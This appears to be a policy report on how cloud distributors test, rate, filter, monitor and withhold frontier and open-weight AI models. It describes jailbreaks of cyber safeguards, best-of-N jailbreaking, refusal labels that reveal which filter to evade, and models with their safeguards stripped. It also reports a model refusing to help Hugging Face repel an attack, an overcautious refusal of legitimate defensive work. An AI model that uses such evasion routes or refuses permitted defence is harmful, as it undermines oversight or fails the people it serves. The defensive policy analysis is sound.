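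Independent researchers had fewer options than Amazon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that most developers offered no official way to report a jailbreak, and that existing reward programmes usually imposed broad secrecy agreements. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

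After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers may publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think political pressure explains the change, since Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is still closed.

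### A scale for jailbreaks

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that it published a draft within days. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled the idea on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

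The draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
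- **Breadth** is how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score zero.

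Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

The table illustrates these rules using Amazon's finding. The middle column uses Anthropic's evidence, and the last column covers a hypothetical case in which the same technique had also uncovered flaws that only Mythos could find.

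| Part of the scale | On Anthropic's evidence | If it had exposed abilities unique to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit | High, perhaps 4 |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but mostly one kind of task | Low to medium |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium: simple wording, followed by manual steps | Medium |
| Discoverability | High: close to ordinary use, and soon described in the press | High |
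| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, probably well above |

On Anthropic's evidence, the last three scores don't affect the rating. A technique that anyone could find and use still rates CJS-0 if it gives attackers nothing they didn't already have. The dispute between Anthropic and the government is therefore almost entirely about the capability gain, and the scale can help only if both sides trust whoever measures that gain.

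The score also depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same answer today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Comparing a model with other tools is sensible, but it means that a jailbreak's rating can fall as other models improve, even if nobody fixes the safeguard.

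A hyperscaler is well placed to measure capability gain because it hosts many models. Amazon could run the same code through the weaker models on Bedrock in an afternoon. It had already included an Opus model in its test, so it may have partly known the size of the gain before anyone called the White House.

CNAS suggested its own four-part test a few days before Anthropic outlined the scale. It overlaps with Anthropic's but rates depth separately, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. That would be a useful addition, since a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps.

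Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported Anthropic's scale but objected to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a high score damages a developer's reputation. They proposed an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and warn every affected developer at the same time. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has handled ordinary software flaws this way since 1988. A clearinghouse would suit distributors too, because they could report a jailbreak of a partner's model without judging its severity alone.

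By November, the Frontier Model Forum had taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Forum had proposed a rating system like the one used for software. The three factors in the headline closely match parts of Anthropic's draft. All three hyperscalers belong to the Forum, so its proposal is more likely to become a common standard than one developer's draft was. It is still a proposal, and a rating does not by itself oblige anyone to fix or withdraw a model. In its own plans, Anthropic promised to start mitigation immediately only for the most severe class.

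### What each position can claim

People who would leave threshold tests to developers can point out that Anthropic did the work that clarified the danger. It compared Fable 5 with at least eight other models and trained the new classifier. Amazon's report, by contrast, contributed to a shutdown that affected customers worldwide and now looks like an overreaction. The shutdown illustrates the harm a false alarm can do, although the government made the decision to recall the model. The case also reflects less well on developers, because after thousands of hours of testing, Anthropic still released a model whose safeguards could be bypassed with a simple change of wording, and it added the new classifier only after the order.

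Those who want hyperscalers to test partner models can reply that Amazon found this gap within two days of the public release, and that its red team then helped to close it. Amazon also raised the alarm about a company in which it had invested billions, which is some evidence that hyperscalers would not always be lenient with their partners. But Amazon tested the safeguards on a product already on sale, so the case supports giving hyperscalers that job and provides little evidence about whether they should repeat a developer's threshold tests.

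The case best supports a separate framework for distributors. Amazon had the staff to find a problem and the power to limit sales on its own platform, but no published rule for what to do next. Such a rule could have required Amazon to compare the result with weaker models, send the details to Anthropic and set a deadline for a fix. If Anthropic missed the deadline, Amazon could have restricted Fable 5 on Bedrock before asking anyone to remove it elsewhere. An exception for an attack under way would have let Amazon warn the government at once.

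Such a framework might not have prevented the recall. At least five other companies reportedly called officials too, and a distributor's policy can't bind the government. But officials would have received a finding with a severity rating and the developer's response, making it harder to mistake a gap in the safety margin for access to everything Mythos could do.

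## What a distributor can withhold or mitigate

Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 ended in a worldwide suspension, but a distributor can also respond to a test result with milder measures. From roughly the mildest to the strongest, it can warn customers, filter prompts and answers, check who its customers are, limit the model to a few customers, monitor their use, delay listing the model, suspend it, or remove it. How much these measures reduce risk depends mostly on how easily someone can get the same model elsewhere.

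| Means | Partner hosting | Developer-run service | Open-weight hosting | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Help honest customers | Mostly the developer's job | Can fill gaps in the model card | Disappear if someone uploads a copy without them |
| Filters | Work alongside the developer's own | The developer's job | Work on this service only | No effect |
| Identity checks | Work unless someone steals a login | Work, and both companies can check | Deter casual misuse | Weak, because one approved user can share the files |
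| Limited access | Works if every seller does the same | The developer's decision | Weak, because others can download the files | Works only before the first public release |
| Monitoring | Works, at a cost to privacy | The developer's job | Works on this service only | No effect |
| Delayed listing | Gives time for fixes, but other sellers may not wait | Weak, because the developer can sell directly | Buys little time once the weights are public | Buys little time unless the developer also waits |
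| Suspension or removal | Stops use on this cloud at once | The developer can do it at once; the cloud company would have to end the hosting | Stops use on this service only | Stops new downloads from this site only |

### Warnings and filters

Warnings help only customers who mean well, because attackers will ignore them. In *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft told customers that xAI's model was not one to "deploy and forget" and advised them to add their own checks and monitor its answers. That is sensible advice for a bank building a chatbot.

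Filters apply to every customer, including those the distributor knows nothing about. According to AWS, when Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Fable 5 on Bedrock, the customer's software receives a refusal and a label for the type of content. The label helps programmers handle refusals, but an attacker can also use it to learn which filter to work around.

A distributor can also require its customers to filter. Under Microsoft's terms for image models from Black Forest Labs, a company that builds the models into an app must filter or review the output, monitor its own users, and cut off any it finds breaking the rules. The company is better placed than Microsoft to do this because it deals with those users directly. But the terms do not commit Microsoft to checking that the company complies.

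Strict filters can also hinder legitimate users in an emergency. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that a commercial frontier model refused to help Hugging Face fight off an attacker in July 2026, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. The refusal did not prevent access to the capability, because another model could provide it.

### Identity checks and the Mythos models

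Identity checks let a company relax its filters for customers it trusts. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

The cloud companies applied a much stricter version to Anthropic's Mythos models. On 7 April 2026, AWS released Mythos Preview on Bedrock in one region, to an initial list of approved organisations. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Anthropic and AWS prioritised companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software. AWS's account teams contacted the organisations on the list.

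The vendor blog WaveSpeed put the total at roughly 50 organisations and reported that Google's and Microsoft's clouds also required approval. This is a weak source, but Anthropic's documents are consistent with it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as available only to approved partners, and the company applies its access rules on every cloud.

At least for Mythos 5, Anthropic chose the customers and AWS enforced the choice. Amazon described the model as available to participants "approved by Anthropic". This arrangement avoids one of the main weaknesses of a distributor acting alone. If each cloud had kept its own list, an organisation that AWS turned down could have tried Google or Microsoft.

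Such close vetting would be hard to extend to Fable 5. A developer can get to know 50 organisations, but more than 100,000 customers run Claude models on AWS. Even a well-vetted customer can lose control of its account. Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring.

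### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Anthropic made such monitoring a condition of using Fable 5. With earlier Claude models on Bedrock, prompts and answers stayed within AWS and Anthropic never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5 when it came out on 9 June, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic.

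AWS told customers that Anthropic required everything they sent and received to be stored for 30 days, and that it also required human review. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

The rule exists because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work.

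Anthropic applied the rule on every cloud, which also kept attackers from choosing the one with the weakest monitoring. Anthropic designed the safeguard, and the distributors had to build it into their services.

This reduced customers' privacy. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock had been valuable because it stood between customers and developers. Companies now had to treat Anthropic as another firm handling their data and revise their contracts and legal assessments. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic.

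In online comments that InfoQ quoted, a German user called the rule a "deal breaker", and another commenter asked how to get the agreement with Anthropic that US law requires for sharing health data. A few anonymous comments don't show how many customers the rule put off, but the legal problems they describe are real.

AWS made matters worse by introducing the setting with the model. According to Farris, security teams had no warning, and one command could change the setting for a whole account. AWS also had a control that let an organisation block data sharing, but published it only after the launch.

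On 10 June, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the retention rule. Microsoft still offered Fable 5 to customers through GitHub Copilot and Foundry, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. It was therefore selling a product on terms it apparently found hard to accept for its own staff, though the two decisions may be consistent, since Microsoft competes with Anthropic and has more reason than most customers to keep its prompts private.

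### Where the data was

AWS wrote that the stored data would leave AWS, but Anthropic wrote that data from Bedrock "stays in AWS". ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that AWS also added a clause on 9 June under which customers consented to "the transfer of Your Content and associated metadata to Anthropic".

Farris suggested that both could be true if AWS stored the data while Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. That would fit Anthropic's statement that a small group of staff can open flagged conversations and that a tamper-proof log records each access. It is harder to reconcile with AWS's warning about its security boundary. Farris noted that neither company had answered clearly in writing.

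AWS has since changed its rules. It now keeps and reviews the data itself, and Anthropic receives none of it. AWS still accepts the old data-sharing setting but applies the new rules to it. AWS says it does not share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether it shared any in June.

The new arrangement is better for privacy but makes some attacks harder to detect. If AWS and Google each keep their own customers' data, neither can see an attacker who splits a project between the two clouds. They could compensate by sharing descriptions of suspicious patterns but not the prompts.

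AWS also stores different amounts of data for different models. AWS says it keeps all Fable traffic, but only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt, and AWS's list of models with stored traffic includes none of the DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM models. AWS may still scan their traffic automatically, but it would have no stored history to search for an attack spread out over time. Its monitoring seems to depend more on what the developer asks for than on what the model can do. A distributor's own framework could correct this by requiring the same monitoring for models of similar ability.

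### The arrangement introduced with Fable 5.1

Anthropic responded to the complaints when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that new safeguards for businesses were meant to give the same protection as storing no data, while letting Anthropic police misuse.

Under the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible customers can keep their records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over time and alert the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and with all three hyperscalers. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable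 models*.

The system suits a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose login has been stolen. It would work badly if the customer itself were the attacker, because the alert would go to the people responsible. Limiting the system to organisations that Anthropic considers eligible reduces this risk. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, and the company can withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

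Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models internally without any stored data. AWS offers this on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. For several months, Anthropic is therefore relying on knowing who these customers are instead of on the monitoring it required in June. That may be reasonable for a large bank, but it shows how much commercial pressure can change a safeguard within three months.

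### Grok 4 on Azure

Microsoft took a stronger measure in 2025 by holding back a partner's model after testing it. It was preparing to offer xAI's Grok 4 on Azure when Grok's pro-Nazi output alarmed people at the company, according to The Verge's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. Microsoft's red team tested the model throughout July, and an unnamed source called some of the early reports "very ugly".

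Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they come out. For Grok 4, it planned a private preview for a small number of customers, according to Çıtak's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (8 August 2025). Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports that Microsoft later opened the model to everyone.

In its announcement, Microsoft wrote that it had worked with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design" and had run a series of safety tests on the model. It also turned on its content filter by default. Microsoft did not mention the red team's early findings or confirm that they had caused the delay. It also did not publish results from before and after the work, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI improved the model or Microsoft's filter masked the problem.

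Microsoft's delay of Grok 4 on Azure is still the clearest case of a hyperscaler withholding a partner's model because of the hyperscaler's own tests. Microsoft did not need a capability threshold, and the reported concern was hateful output, not weapons or cyberattacks. xAI had already released Grok 4, so the delay did not keep it off the market, but xAI had a commercial reason to cooperate while it waited for access to Azure's customers. A distributor can influence a developer in this way even when customers can easily get the model elsewhere.

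### Suspension and removal

A distributor can quickly suspend access to a closed model. InfoQ reported that on 12 June, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the government's order, and that AWS did so while leaving other Claude models available. Anthropic could withdraw the models everywhere because it controlled its own service and every cloud company complied.

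The developer of an open-weight model can delay access to it only before publishing the weights. In August, Z.ai postponed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, Axios reported. It used the time to test the model with selected security partners, then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions. No distributor could have arranged a comparable delay after the release.

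A repository that removes one altered copy often leaves many others. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised as having had its refusals stripped out "for offensive cyber". The same user's other unrestricted models stayed up. In July, the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

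Hugging Face bans models designed for break-ins or for writing malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for either. The company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives the site an owner with a threshold framework, though that framework contains little about models Nvidia only hosts.

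Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards, but that there was a gap between this and offering such models to everyone. The gap is probably small. The House Homeland Security Committee said that removing a leading Chinese model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and free tools now automate the work. Taking down the modified copies would mainly stop people who lack the money, skill or patience to make their own.

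### Chinese open-weight models in American companies

The House committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on 20 November 2026 that shows how far open-weight models can spread without a distributor. The chairs of both committees warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Airbnb could keep using Alibaba's Qwen models even if every cloud company removed them from its catalogue, because it runs its own customised copies on servers in the United States. One of these copies helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and the company's assistant. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

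DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model in a larger system. An attacker who uses a model only to find flaws could switch much faster. Removing a popular model could therefore cause more trouble for businesses that built products on a cloud company's version of it than for the people the removal was meant to stop.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report's recommendations include listing the AI models inside each product and banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures apply to buyers, and the government can restrict their use of a model regardless of where they got it. The chairs are mainly concerned with dependence on China and national security, so their report is better evidence of how widely companies use these models than of how much a cloud company's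 refusal to offer them would reduce misuse.

### When refusing to host reduces risk

A rough formula shows what a refusal can achieve. Let q be the share of would-be attackers who would use a particular distributor, w the share of those who switch to another source if it refuses, and v the usefulness of that other source compared with the first, from 0 to 1. If all attackers are equally dangerous, the refusal prevents this share of the harm:

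q × (1 − w × v)

The values in the table are invented.

| Case | q | w | v | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud company drops a closed model that others still sell | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Every seller withholds a closed model, and most attackers use a weaker open-weight one | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% |
| The same, after the open-weight model has caught up | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| All the large clouds refuse to run an open-weight model, so attackers need other hardware | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | About 42% |

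Nobody seems to have measured how many real attackers switch, but there is some evidence about how quickly the alternatives improve. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and concluded that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Limiting Mythos Preview to approved organisations seems to have given defenders a similar amount of time. In September, five months after Mythos Preview went onto Bedrock, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. GLM-5.3 did less well on a broader index of cyber tests, so it may not have matched Mythos Preview on everything. Still, withholding a closed model reduces risk for months, not years,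 and most of the benefit depends on defenders using that time to fix their software.

For open-weight models, the main obstacle a distributor can create is the need for other hardware. The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in gigabytes, is roughly

parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 372 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold. GLM-5.3, released two months later, is better at hacking but has 320 billion parameters and would need 160 gigabytes, less than half as much. Either model would fit on a single powerful rented server.

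Computing costs matter more to an attacker with thousands of targets. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so $10,000 would pay for roughly 217 attempts. If losing access to an efficient cloud service tripled the cost, the same money would pay for about 72. That would limit how many attacks a criminal group could attempt, but it would make little difference to a well-funded government.

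The hyperscalers also rent out the hardware needed to run these models. If AWS refused to offer GLM-5.3 on Bedrock, a customer could download the model and run it on a rented AWS server, where Bedrock's filters and monitoring would not apply. AWS might then know less about any misuse than if it had hosted the model. For an open-weight model that is already widely available, a cloud company may reduce risk more by offering it with good filters and monitoring than by refusing. Refusal is more useful when the other large clouds also refuse and all of them check who is renting enough chips to run the model at scale.
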